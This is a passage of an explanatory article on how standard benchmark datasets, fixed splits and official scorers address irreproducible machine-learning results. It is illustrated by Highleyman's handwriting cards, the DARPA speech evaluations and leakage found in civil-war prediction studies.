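# Standard benchmark datasets and fixed train-test splits as a defence against irreproducible machine-learning results

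## What a benchmark fixes and why results fail to repeat

A machine-learning benchmark is a shared task with a fixed dataset, a fixed split into training and test data, and an agreed score. Researchers use benchmarks to decide whether a new method is better than an old one. Benchmarks also guard against results that fail to repeat. A researcher who chooses the data, split, preprocessing and score can honestly arrive at a result that nobody else will reproduce. Using the same published data and split removes some of those choices.

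*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists four components of a benchmark: a learning problem that states what to predict, a standardised dataset split into a training part and an evaluation part, a metric, and a leaderboard, which is a public ranking of methods by their score. Hawks, von Laszewski and colleagues (2025), in *An MLCommons Scientific Benchmarks Ontology*, give a definition written for the benchmarking consortium MLCommons that also requires numbered versions of the data, a reference solution and a protocol for reproducing it. They found that many scientific "benchmarks" do not meet this definition, often because they have a dataset but no concrete task, or a metric that is not defined.

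### From data to a score

Most classic benchmarks involve supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples labelled with the right answer. Suppose a researcher wants a program to tell from a chest X-ray whether the patient has pneumonia. She starts with several thousand X-rays, each labelled with a radiologist's verdict, and divides them into a training set for fitting the model, a validation set for choosing among its settings, and a test set for measuring the finished model. She then preprocesses the images by cropping them, evening out the brightness and discarding the unreadable ones. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions on the training set mostly match the labels. She tunes the model by training several versions under different settings, such as how long training runs, and keeping the version that does best on the validation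 set. She runs the model on the test set only after tuning, and computes a score such as accuracy, the share of X-rays it predicts correctly.

Behind the score is an average. For each test example a loss function ℓ compares the model's prediction with the label and returns a penalty. If the measure is the error rate, the penalty is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The empirical error of a model f on n test examples, with inputs x and labels y, is the mean penalty:

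empirical error = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Nobody cares much about those particular n X-rays. What matters is the expected error, the mean penalty over the whole population that supplied them:

expected error = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

where E is the average over random draws of an input X and its label Y from that population.

Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together make the empirical error a good estimate of the expected error. The test data must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them. The test examples must be drawn independently from the same distribution, and there must be enough of them for the average error to be stable. Weaker conditions are sometimes enough. A researcher who adjusts a model after seeing its test score breaks the first condition, but the estimate may still hold with a wider margin of error. The three conditions do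 not guarantee that the estimate holds under a distribution shift, where two sets of examples come from different populations, such as X-rays from hospitals with different scanners and patients.

A test score measures the performance of one trained model, whereas research papers mostly make claims about the learning algorithm that produced it. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) distinguish the two in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*. Running the same algorithm on a different sample of X-rays, or from a different random starting point, produces a different model with a different expected error. A claim about the algorithm is therefore a claim about its average expected error over training sets of a given size and over random starting points. Tuning counts as part of the algorithm, provided it uses only the training data. The score from one random split is an unbiased but often noisy estimate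 of that average.

### What it means to repeat a result

A second researcher who doubts the pneumonia result could rerun the original code on the original data, rebuild the experiment with her own code, or see whether the same conclusion holds on new data. People in the field call all of these "reproducing" the result. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, reviewed 101 papers on the subject and sorted them into eight categories. About 17% dealt mainly with whether another team can get the results from the original code and data, and only 4% with whether the original code gives similar results on new data.

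Semmelrock, Ross-Hellauer and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research*, offer a more usable scheme, taken from Odd Erik Gundersen. An experiment is reproducible if independent investigators can draw the same conclusions by following the original investigators' documentation. That documentation may be a written description alone, a description with code, a description with data, or all three. The scheme also distinguishes three levels of reproducibility by how closely the repetition must match the original. Suppose the original paper reported 91% accuracy for a new method and 88% for an old one. Outcome reproducibility requires the repeated experiment to give the same or nearly the same figures. If it gives 87% and 84%, the outcome differs, but the experiment still has analysis reproducibility because the same analysis favours the new method. Interpretation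 reproducibility is the loosest level, since the outcome and analysis may both differ as long as the researcher reaches the same interpretation.

When the original team shares more of its code and data, a result is easier to repeat, but repeating it is weaker evidence that it holds in other settings. Running the same code on the same data will probably return the original number even if a mistake produced it. Repeating the result with new code and new data is a much harder test, so success is stronger evidence.

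A benchmark supplies the data part of the documentation. A second team can write its own version of a method, run it on the same test examples, and know that any discrepancy comes from the code, the training or chance. Semmelrock and colleagues list standardised datasets and evaluation among the drivers of reproducibility. They argue that such datasets can include a specified split and a record of origin, and that they spare each group from collecting its own data and making its own mistakes. The drawbacks they name are privacy and a poor fit to niche problems.

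Semmelrock and colleagues cite a review of 257 papers in radiomics, the extraction of measurements from medical images. Only 16 of those papers shared their data or used public data. Even when materials are available, attempts to repeat results often fail. In a 2018 challenge at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference, volunteers tried to reproduce 95 papers from whatever the authors had provided. According to the blog post *What is a claim in ML-oriented research* (2021), 32.7% of the reported attempts reproduced most of the work in the paper.

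### Analyst degrees of freedom

Some of these failures come from missing code or from random variation in training. Others come from researchers' choices, and the clearest account of how such choices produce false results is from psychology. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) introduced the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for decisions made while collecting and analysing data: whether to gather more, which observations to exclude, which measures to combine. They simulated experiments in which no effect existed and counted how often a researcher could still report a statistically significant one. The nominal rate was 5%, but letting the researcher choose between two correlated outcome measures, or combine them, raised it to 9.5%. When the researcher could also add ten observations per group after a first test that was not significant, control for gender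 or not, and drop one of three experimental conditions, the rate reached 61%. They also ran a real experiment with 20 undergraduates and, by the ordinary standards of their field, reached the impossible conclusion that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" makes people nearly a year and a half younger.

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that the problem extends beyond researchers who try many analyses and publish what works. A researcher may run a single analysis, chosen for good reasons, and still get a misleading result if different data would have led her to a different and equally reasonable analysis. In the X-ray case, she might notice that the model does badly on blurred images from a portable scanner and reasonably decide to exclude them. She would probably never have thought to do so had the model done well on them, so her score is too high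 even though she did not try several analyses and pick the best.

Analyst degrees of freedom are the defensible choices a researcher can make that can change the reported result. Wicherts, Veldkamp and colleagues (2016) counted 34 in psychology in *Degrees of Freedom in Planning, Running, Analyzing, and Reporting Psychological Studies*. An official scorer is a single published program that computes the benchmark's score. Provenance metadata record where each example came from, how its makers processed and labelled it, and which version and split it belongs to. A standard split is one published assignment of examples to training and test sets that every researcher is expected to use. A typical machine-learning study involves at least the choices below.

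| Choice | Shared dataset | Standard split | Official scorer | Provenance metadata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which examples to collect | removes | – | – | reveals |
| Which version of the data to use | partly | – | – | removes |
| Which examples to leave out | partly | – | – | reveals |
| Which examples train and which test | – | removes | – | reveals |
| Whether one patient's images may fall on both sides | – | removes | – | reveals |
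| How to preprocess | partly | – | – | reveals |
| Which metric, and whose code computes it | – | – | removes | – |
| Where to set the cut-off for a positive answer | – | – | partly | – |
| How hard to tune the new method and its rivals | – | – | – | – |
| How many runs to make, from which random starting points | – | – | – | – |
| Which runs and which benchmarks to report | – | – | – | – |

Shared datasets have worked less well in practice than the table suggests. In research on recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products, people often prune a public dataset before using it, and *FINALLY* (2026) warns that benchmarks with identical names can therefore refer to different experimental conditions. Authors also fail to report preprocessing steps they regard as routine. *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends implementing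 at least two defensible versions of any step that a paper omits, because a step that barely changes the overall score can substantially change the scores for individual classes.

Provenance metadata mostly make the choices behind a benchmark visible, which matters most for the train-test split. If a dataset of pupils' results has no field for school or teacher, nobody can tell whether classmates appear in both the training and test sets, or create a better split. *Limited Structural Reliability in Public Educational Prediction Benchmarks* (2026) treats the absence of such fields as enough on its own to rule out strong claims based on a dataset.

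The choice of scorer can change a result. *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (2025) reports that three widely used evaluation packages for recommender systems can give significantly different results for the same algorithm, even when researchers align the settings. The variation caused by package defaults is sometimes larger than the improvement a paper claims. Fixing the scorer does less to control the cut-off, the predicted probability above which the program answers "pneumonia". Accuracy depends on this cut-off, and *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives the usual rule that researchers must set it on validation data, never on test data.

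The last three rows are empty, but they are important. *Unreflected Use of Tabular Data Repositories Can Undermine Research Quality* (2025) revisits a well-known comparison of methods for data in tables, keeping the datasets and train-test splits and changing only how carefully two of the methods were tuned. No strong pattern from the original comparison remained. Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021) examined reporting in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*. They took a finished comparison of 13 methods on 18 medical datasets and varied four things: which datasets to count, which of two metrics to use, how to fill in a score when a method crashed, and how to combine scores into one ranking. The ranking of the methods depended on these choices, although all the options were defensible.

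A shared dataset does little by itself to make results repeatable, as Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) show in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*. They cite a study in which 29 teams examined the same records to see whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players; 20 teams found significant evidence of bias and 9 did not. They then gave AI agents three such problems, with the data, the hypothesis and the quantity to estimate all fixed. Of 4,946 analyses, 3,303 passed an automated audit of their methods, and these still disagreed, on one problem even about the direction of the effect. The share of conclusions supporting the hypothesis also differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between agents told that it was implausible and agents urged to find support for it. Most of a benchmark's advantage over a merely public dataset comes from having held-out answers to check results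 against, which these problems lacked.

### The best of twenty

Held-out answers have a weakness of their own, and simple arithmetic shows its size. Suppose a test set has 1,000 cases and a model's true accuracy is 80%. The score will vary from one such test set to another, with a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0126, or about 1.3 percentage points.

Suppose that 20 models all have a true accuracy of exactly 80%, that their scores vary independently, and that only the best one is published. The largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the published model will score about 82.4%, or 2.4 points above its true accuracy. On a fresh test set it will most likely score around 80%, and the drop will look like a failure to reproduce the result.

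The excess grows slowly with the number of attempts, so the best of 100 scores about 3.2 points too high. It shrinks as the test set grows, and with 10,000 cases the best of 20 scores only about 0.7 points too high. It also shrinks when models get the same hard cases wrong, as models on a common test set tend to. If the correlation between any two scores is 0.5, the 2.4-point excess falls to 1.7.

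A test set of 1,000 examples is realistic. Eve and colleagues found that more than half of the most heavily used datasets on OpenML, a public repository, have fewer than 1,000 examples in total. A popular test of program-writing has 974. *Dataset splitting*, a University of Cambridge course handout, describes a student with 1,000 items who keeps 100 for testing. Her method scores 64% against a rival's 68%, and she then thinks of a setting to change. The standard error of each score is nearly 5 points, so a few tries at the setting could put her ahead with no real improvement. A validation set is meant to prevent this. If she uses it to choose between settings, the winner's validation score is inflated, but its score on an untouched test set is not. According to the handout, she should ideally use the test data only once.

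A standard split does nothing to stop the selection. A leaderboard even makes a point of displaying the maximum.

### The defence and its premises

The argument for standard datasets and fixed splits goes like this. Results fail to repeat in part because researchers make defensible choices that others would have made differently or never hear about. A benchmark makes several of those choices once, in public, for everybody. So other researchers can obtain a benchmark score again, and a difference between two scores on the same benchmark is evidence of a difference between the methods. To get from there to a conclusion about how well the methods really work, one needs four premises:

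1. The shared data are sound.
2. The split is representative of the use that the test stands for.
3. The test set stays informative under reuse.
4. The training data are known.

Soundness matters more for shared data than for private data, because a mislabelled benchmark spoils every paper that uses it rather than just one. The results of those papers will still agree with one another, since they all contain the same errors.

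A fixed split can be unrepresentative because it was badly drawn or through bad luck, since it is a single draw. Eve and colleagues split a dataset 20 times and averaged the results. In the best case, their estimate was as steady as one from a test set about 11 times larger. A field that settles on one split gives up that precision so that its results can be compared.

The premise about reuse has looked doubtful from the start. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, recalls that statistical theory recommended keeping test sets in a vault, but machine-learning researchers put them on the internet, where the popular ones draw millions of downloads and evaluations. Training data have become a problem too, the essay explains, because language models learn from enormous collections of web text and evaluators usually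 cannot tell what a model was trained on.

Leakage, contamination and adaptive overfitting can all make a model's test score misleadingly high. Leakage occurs when a model is evaluated with information it would not have in the use the evaluation is meant to represent, as when X-rays of one patient appear in both the training and test sets. Contamination is a form of leakage in which the training data contains test questions, answers or close copies of them. Adaptive overfitting is the inflation of test scores that occurs when researchers choose or revise models based on earlier scores on the same test set. It is the hardest of the three to find by inspecting the data, because it can occur even when no test example has entered a training set.

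## Highleyman's characters and the DARPA speech tests

The first machine-learning benchmark grew out of a failed attempt to reproduce someone else's result. *Pattern Recognition and Reading by Machine* (Bledsoe and Browning, 1959) described a way for a computer to read characters. An image of a character falls on a grid of photocells, which the method groups into 75 pairs. Each cell registers light or dark, so a pair has four possible states. For every state of every pair, the computer stores a row of 36 bits, one for each letter and digit. To learn an image of the letter I, the program marks the I bit in the row for each state the image produces. To read an unknown character, it looks up the rows for that character's 75 states and picks the letter or digit marked in the most rows.

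In the same year, Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky of Bell Labs designed a scanner for comparing such methods before anyone built special machines for them. They gathered the 26 capital letters and 10 digits from each of 50 writers, 1,800 characters in all. The scanner turned each character into a 12-by-12 grid of black and white points, which they stored on punch cards. They tried Bledsoe's method on these characters and published an analysis saying they could not reproduce his results.

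*Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) describes what happened next. Bledsoe had expected much better figures and asked for the data, and Highleyman mailed the cards to Sandia Labs. Bledsoe trained his program on the characters of 40 writers and tested it on those of the other 10, in what may have been the first use of a train-test split. After some tuning, he got an error rate of about 60%, compared with about 97% for random guessing among 36 characters. Bledsoe replied that the dataset was too small and that good performance might take 1,000 alphabets.

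This narrowed the dispute, though it did not vindicate Bledsoe's original results. While the two sides were using different characters, the gap could have come from the handwriting or from a mistake in the Bell Labs version of his program. But Bledsoe also did badly when he ran the experiment himself on the Bell Labs cards, so such a mistake could not be the whole explanation.

Highleyman also sent the cards to Chao Kong Chow at the Burroughs Corporation, who used Bledsoe's split and got 41.7%. Later John Munson, Richard Duda and Peter Hart at the Stanford Research Institute ran more extensive experiments. They also asked people to read the characters, to check informally how legible they were.

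| Who read the characters | How | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bledsoe | His own method, after tuning | about 60% |
| Munson, Duda and Hart | Copying the label of the most similar training character | 47.5% |
| Chow | Statistical decision theory | 41.7% |
| Munson, Duda and Hart | A trained classifier using 84 edge detectors | 31.7% |
| Human readers | By eye | 15.7% |

Bledsoe's and Chow's figures can be compared directly, as two figures from 1959 normally could not. Both men trained their programs on the same 1,440 characters and tested them on the same 360, so neither could have scored higher by finding neater handwriting. Because Bledsoe had divided the cards by writer, both scores also measured how well a program reads handwriting from people outside the training set. With 360 test characters, the standard error of Chow's score is about 2.6 percentage points, so the 18-point lead is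 far too large to put down to chance. The true uncertainty is somewhat greater, because the 360 characters came from only ten people and one untidy writer could make 36 of them hard to read.

Even with a common split, the data were inadequate. Programs had only 40 examples of each character to learn from, and many characters were barely legible on the 12 by 12 grid. Human readers made about half as many errors as the best program, so some of the program's errors were probably on images that nobody could read. Munson, Duda and Hart called their own error rates "still far too high to be practical". They asked for grids of at least 20 by 20 points and hundreds or even thousands of samples of each character. Researchers did not widely have such data until the MNIST digits decades later.

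Few people used the cards. Highleyman offered a copy to anyone who would pay for duplication and postage, but Hardt and Recht estimate that fewer than twenty copies existed. He left pattern recognition in 1963, and by the late 1980s, when benchmarks became common in machine learning, hardly anyone remembered Highleyman's. Duda and Hart preserved one lesson in their 1973 textbook, which warned against "training on the testing data".

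### The DARPA speech programme

In speech recognition, research funders pushed for shared tests. John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, attacked the field in 1969 for producing elaborate systems and no reliable knowledge. "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamour," he wrote. The linguist Mark Liberman says the United States funded no research on speech recognition or machine translation from 1975 to 1986, and he blames Pierce's criticisms.

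Researchers can make a speech recognition system look better than it is, without lying, by demonstrating it in a quiet room with a speaker whose voice it has been trained on and sentences it recognises accurately. Charles Wayne, a programme manager at the defence research agency DARPA, got funding for speech research restarted in 1986 by taking those choices away from researchers. Every group would work on the same data, and a neutral body would define the test and the score. This arrangement is now called the common task method.

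The neutral body was the National Bureau of Standards, renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1988. Its work for the programme, listed in Pallett's *National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)* (1989), included distributing speech recordings, selecting the test material for each round and writing a uniform scoring program. Its staff also put recordings on CD-ROM, the first use of the format for speech data in the United States.

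Those recordings were an early version of TIMIT, named after Texas Instruments and MIT. The full collection has 630 speakers reading ten sentences each, about five hours of speech, and DARPA intended it for basic research on the sounds of English. It came with thorough documentation and a split into training and test sets. NIST's *DARPA TIMIT* tabulates how speakers and dialects are distributed between the two sets. The records also show that most of the speakers worked for Texas Instruments, 70% were men and 92% were white. Hardt and Recht connect this narrowness with the racial and demographic biases of early speech recognisers.

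The main competition used Resource Management, a second collection of spoken requests in a naval setting. The contractor BBN wrote about 950 sentence patterns and expanded them into 2,800 sentences with a vocabulary of roughly 1,000 words. Texas Instruments recorded people reading the sentences.

### Word error rate

Scoring a character reader is simple because each image has one right answer. A speech recogniser may drop or add a word, which shifts every later word out of position. The scorer therefore has to line up the system's output with the correct transcript, called the reference, before counting mistakes. For example, a speaker might say "Show the ships in the Bering Strait" and the system might return "Show ships in the herring strait now".

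| Reference | SHOW | THE | SHIPS | IN | THE | BERING | STRAIT | – |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Output** | SHOW | – | SHIPS | IN | THE | HERRING | STRAIT | NOW |
| **Error** | | deletion | | | | substitution | | insertion |

The word error rate is the number of substitutions, deletions and insertions divided by the number of words in the reference:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N = (1 + 1 + 1) / 7 ≈ 43%

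The system got five of the seven words right, or 71%. This share and the word error rate do not add up to 100% because of insertions, and enough insertions can push the error rate above 100%.

This count depends on what the scorer treats as a word. In the first tests, BBN's system returned "San Diego" as two words, while the reference had the single word SAN-DIEGO. A naive scorer would count two errors, a substitution and an insertion, even though the system had recognised the name correctly. The programme therefore needed a transcription convention. Under the rules in *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1987), HONG-KONG is one word, BERING STRAIT is two and the year 1987 is three.

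In March 1987 each site still used its own scoring software. By October the Bureau had combined the best features of several sites' programs into a standard one. Pallett (1988) sets out its rules in *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures*. The program searches for the alignment of the two strings with the lowest total penalty. Matching words carry no penalty, a deletion carries the same penalty as an insertion, and a deletion plus an insertion carry a higher penalty than one substitution.

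Melvyn Hunt of Canada's National Research Council measured the bias in these rules by simulation. Because the program chooses one substitution over a deletion and an insertion, it pairs unrelated words by chance. For a good recogniser the effect was negligible, with an estimated insertion rate of 2.46% against a true 2.54%. For a very poor one, the program put deletions at 0.16% when the true figure was 26.9%, and insertions at 73.2% when it was 100%. Adding up all the poor recogniser's errors gives a word error rate of about 154% instead of 181%. The official scorer therefore understated the gap between weak and strong systems.

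The scoring of homophones also changed. The 1987 tests counted it as an error if a speaker said "two" and the system wrote "to", although the words sound the same. From June 1988, such substitutions no longer counted as errors when the system had no grammar to help it choose, a rule that *June 1988 Benchmark Tests* traces to Kai-Fu Lee's dissertation on the recogniser SPHINX. Scores without a grammar therefore improved slightly between rounds for a reason unrelated to the technology. Anyone rerunning the first test can still apply the original rule, because the instructions in *Resource Management Test* specify the setting that counts homophones as errors.

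### The Resource Management tests of 1987 and 1988

BBN and Carnegie Mellon University took part in the first round, in March 1987. BBN's system was speaker-dependent, meaning it had trained on the voices of the people who would test it, and Carnegie Mellon's was speaker-independent. Each system was tested on 100 sentences. The organisers had planned on 1,200, but cut the number because the systems were so slow.

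The round also included live tests as a check on demonstrations. Three visitors went to each laboratory and read 30 sentences aloud into the same model of microphone that Texas Instruments had used. The systems processed only three to five sentences in the half hour set aside for live recognition, and staff ran the rest later. After two rounds, Pallett reported that error rates for the visitors were similar to those for the recorded speakers, but higher than for some of the practised speakers laboratories used in their own demonstrations. The recordings were evidently a fairer guide than a demonstration, and the organisers dropped the live tests in June 1988.

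In March 1987, participants could train speaker-independent systems on TIMIT or any other recordings. Each site also chose its own grammar, the set of rules about which words may follow which. A site with a tight grammar could therefore outscore a site whose system was better at recognising sounds. Perplexity is roughly the number of words among which a recogniser must choose at each point, and without a grammar it was about 1,000 in this task. BBN's word-pair grammar, which lists the permitted pairs of neighbouring words, reduced it to about 60.

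Both sites had the text of all the sentences from which the Bureau drew the test, and Pallett acknowledged that some grammars had been fitted to that list, including the test sentences. This made those grammars tight, but it is leakage, since real users do not confine themselves to sentences on a list. Pallett's rules prohibited tuning a system by repeated runs on the test material, but made exceptions for demonstrating the effect of different grammars, algorithms and system designs. He conceded that these exceptions were broad enough to amount to training on the test material and would limit its future use.

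The Bureau also made mistakes in selecting sentences. It described its choice for the speaker-dependent test as random, but it had typically taken the first 25 sentences on each speaker's tape. People tend to read carefully at the start of a session and more casually later, so a test built from early sentences is probably too easy. In October 1987 the Bureau reused 40 sentences because BBN's system had made errors on them in March. The aim was to show progress, but nobody completed the analysis. Mixing these sentences with new ones lowered the overall score, and any other laboratory that ran the same set would have had an unfair advantage over BBN.

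For June 1988 the organisers closed several of the gaps. They tested speaker-dependent and speaker-independent systems on the same 300 sentences, 25 from each of 12 speakers. Every site had to run its system once with no grammar and once with BBN's word-pair grammar, changing nothing else. Participants also agreed on standard training data for speaker-independent systems, after discovering that 8 of the 12 test speakers were among the 80 in the existing training set. The test was meant to use unfamiliar voices, but a system trained on all 80 speakers would already have been trained on two thirds of those in the test. Removing the eight left a standard set of 72 speakers and 2,880 sentences.

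Results from before the change remained awkward to use. All the data for Lee's SPHINX experiments came from one public collection, but he had combined it in his own way, training on 105 speakers and pooling test speakers from the two 1987 rounds. *About the Training and Test Material Used for SPHINX* warns that this makes it difficult to compare his figures directly with results on either round alone.

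The organisers held some recordings back for later rounds. In October 1989 participants received 300 new sentences for each type of system, and *October 1989 Benchmark Tests* describes an additional "Test/Retest Set" of sentences from the previous February. A system that improved on the old sentences but did poorly on the new ones would have come under suspicion. The rules still allowed two training sets, the standard 72 speakers or an enlarged set of 109. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *Resource Management Complete Set 2.0* contains the scoring software and the test material from all five rounds between 1987 and 1989, so researchers today can repeat the tests under the original rules.

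### Fixing the training data and the language model

By the early 1990s the Resource Management sentences had become too artificial, and DARPA moved on to people reading from the *Wall Street Journal*. The new collection was divided into training, development and formal evaluation sets. The planning committee could not agree on how much to standardise. Doddington reports in *CSR Corpus Development* that some members wanted no limits on training material, because adding data was an obvious way to improve performance. Others put measuring progress first and wanted every site to train on the same data. The committee settled for a list of "recommended" conditions. In the trial evaluation of February 1992, sites chose different items from the list, and few of their results were comparable. Only two of the test sets had results from more than one site, one with two sites and the other with three.

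The November 1993 evaluation accommodated both camps by requiring each site to run the main test twice, as Kubala, Bellegarda and colleagues explain in *The Hub and Spoke Paradigm for CSR Evaluation*. In the open condition (P0), a site could use any training data. In the controlled condition (C1), the organisers fixed nearly everything except the part of the system under study.

A recogniser of that period had two main parts. The acoustic model estimates how well a stretch of sound fits each possible word, and the language model estimates how likely each word is to follow the words before it. A better language model can make up for a weak acoustic model, because it can predict "Strait" after "Bering" with little evidence from the sound. Under C1 every site had to use the same language model, which Doug Paul of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory had built from about 35 million words of the newspaper.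 C1 also limited the acoustic training data to about 62 hours of speech. With these held constant, a difference between two sites' scores had to come mostly from their acoustic models.

Suppose laboratory A has a word error rate of 12% in the open condition and 17% in the controlled one, while laboratory B has 13% and 14%. A's complete system is better even though its acoustic model is worse, because A uses extra data, has a better language model or adapts to the speakers during the test. Other researchers who saw only the open scores might have copied A's acoustic model instead of B's.

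C1 let a site take its 62 hours from either 284 speakers who had each read a little or 37 who had each read a lot, and spend as long as it liked on tuning. Chance also affected results, since a typical test had ten speakers reading 20 to 40 sentences each.

The evaluation also offered nine optional tests, the "spokes", on special problems such as background noise and unfamiliar microphones. Each site ran its own system with and without a particular technique. Kubala and colleagues advise against comparing spoke scores between sites, because one site might have used a much stronger language model than another. The spoke scores were therefore fit only for judging a technique within one laboratory, although other scores from the same evaluation could be used to rank laboratories.

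### What the programme achieved

Researchers disliked the scheme at first. Liberman recalls complaints that it was "like being in first grade again", because someone told them exactly what to do and then tested them over and over. Engineers who shared Pierce's view objected that measurement could not make an impossible project succeed, any more than it could turn water into gasoline.

Liberman replies to both groups that the programme worked. He credits it with reviving a field that then enjoyed three decades of nearly continuous funding, and says many groups valued the shared tests enough to take part without being paid. The computational linguist Kenneth Church, whom Hardt and Recht quote, similarly says that funding could start because the project was "glamour-and-deceit-proof", and could continue because sponsors could see error rates fall from year to year. Church also thinks the tests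 changed how people worked. Researchers who had objected to two tests a year began testing themselves every hour, keeping whatever change lowered the error rate.

These are the recollections of admirers, and there is no comparable field that went without shared tests over the same years to compare with. Computers also became much faster and training collections much larger, which would have improved speech recognition however it was evaluated. But people closer to the events describe similar effects. Doddington dates the first serious advances in speaker-independent recognition to work on TIMIT and Resource Management. Kubala and colleagues, who included many of the competitors, report that the competition spread new techniques rapidly among laboratories around the world. Eleven research groups entered in 1993, up from two in March 1987.

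Hourly testing on a single test set would soon have made its scores unreliable. The DARPA programme gave researchers separate development recordings for daily experiments and, from 1989, used previously unreleased sentences for its formal tests.

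## Predicting civil war and life outcomes: separate protocols and a common test

DARPA could impose a common test on speech laboratories because it paid for their work. Most sciences that took up machine learning later had no such funder, and each research group chose its own data, split and preprocessing. Political scientists worked this way when predicting whether a country would have a civil war in a given year from facts such as its income, its poverty rate and whether it was a democracy. Their traditional tool was logistic regression, which multiplies each variable by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. From 2016, several papers reported that more complex methods predicted civil wars much better, sometimes almost perfectly.

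Kapoor and Narayanan re-analysed these results in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023). From 124 papers, they kept the 12 that predicted civil war, used a train-test split and shared their complete code and data. Four of the 12 claimed that complex models beat logistic regression. Kapoor and Narayanan found errors in exactly those four, all published in top-ten political science journals. Their preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), gives the scores before and after correction.

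| Paper | Error | Reported: complex model / best logistic regression | Corrected: complex model / best logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues (2016) | Filled gaps in training and test data together | 0.94 / 0.90 | 0.64 / 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) | Reused a file with gaps already filled | 0.91 / 0.77 | 0.75 / 0.79 |
| Wang (2019) | Reused the same file | 0.94 / 0.80 | 0.82 / 0.81 |
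| Kaufman and colleagues (2019) | Used variables that encode the outcome | 0.990 / 0.987 | 0.974 / 0.972 |

The first three rows give the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen case of war than to a randomly chosen case of peace. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The last row gives accuracy.

Sharing data made the problem worse. Muchlinski and colleagues released their training data with the missing values already filled in. The next two papers split that file into training and test sets, but filling in the values before the split had already leaked information between the two sets. The original data did not record whether a war began in 777 rows. The released file marks all 777 as peace, and no code came with it to explain why. Metadata on how each value arose would have exposed the problem.

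Wang's paper was a critique of Muchlinski and colleagues, and Neunhoeffer and Sternberg wrote another. *REFORMS*, a later set of recommendations for machine-learning-based science, cites the second critique for showing that model selection had used the evaluation data. Muchlinski and colleagues answered both critiques with revised code, but it still contained the error in filling in missing data, which none of the critics had noticed.

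Kaufman and colleagues made a different mistake. They gave their models predictors from a public dataset that included how many civil wars were in progress according to other research projects, and how long a war lasted, a column that was blank unless a war had begun that year. Once Kapoor and Narayanan removed these columns, no model beat the simple rule that a country at war last year will be at war this year, which is right 97.5% of the time.

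The corrected scores do not show that logistic regression is better either. Muchlinski and colleagues' test set had 896 cases and only 19 wars, so an AUC of 0.64 has a standard error of about 0.07. Nine of the 12 papers reported no significance test or margin of error when comparing models. One of them, by Blair and Sambanis, was free of leakage, but its test set contained only 11 outbreaks of war. Its model scored 0.85, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.66 to 0.95, and the model's lead over its rivals was not statistically significant.

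### How filling gaps leaks the answer

Muchlinski and colleagues used a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Their separate test set was missing more than 95% of its values, including every value for 70 of the 90 variables. To fill the gaps, they ran a program on the training and test rows together. The program used the outcome, war or peace, to estimate the missing values.

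The table below shows the effect with invented figures for one variable, agricultural exports as a share of the economy.

| Case | Set | Outcome | Recorded value | Filled using all rows and outcomes | Filled from training rows, ignoring outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | training | peace | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| B | training | peace | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| C | training | war | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| D | training | war | 32% | 32% | 32% |
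| E | test | peace | missing | 10% | 20% |
| F | test | war | missing | 30% | 20% |

In the leaky version, the program uses the answers for E and F to set their values. F is a war, so it gets 30%, the average for wars, and E gets 10%, the average for peace. A model trained on cases A to D learns that a high share goes with war, so it classifies both test cases correctly. In the clean version, both cases get 20%, the average of all the training rows, and the model cannot tell them apart. That is the right result, because the data contain no information about either.

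The leak helped the random forest more than the other methods, so it could change their ranking. In the real data, the filled-in values for peace clustered in a narrow range. A decision tree can isolate such a range with two cut-offs, but logistic regression has a single weight per variable, so its predicted risk can only rise or only fall as the variable grows. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the error and reran the models, the forest's score fell by 0.31 and those of the three logistic regressions fell by between 0.14 and 0.26.

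They also simulated the leak. They generated 2,000 cases, half of them wars, with one variable that averaged one standard deviation higher in the wars. With complete data, no method can classify more than about 69% of such cases correctly. They then deleted up to 95% of the variable's values, filled the gaps as Muchlinski and colleagues had, and measured a random forest's accuracy on the test half. The more values they deleted, the more accurate the forest appeared.

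Joint preprocessing is seldom this damaging. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) ran clean and leaky versions of the same analyses on 2,047 tabular datasets. Fitting rescaling and similar steps to all the data, rather than only the training data, changed the average AUC by no more than 0.005. Choosing among models by their test scores raised it by 0.040. The civil war case was extreme because nearly all the test values were missing and the program used the outcomes to fill them in.

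### Eight types of leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan sort leakage into eight types. A standard split deals with some of them and can make others permanent.

| Type | Example | Would a standard split prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| No test set | Reporting how well a model fits its own training data | Yes |
| Preprocessing training and test data together | Filling gaps from all rows | Yes, if users process the two sets separately |
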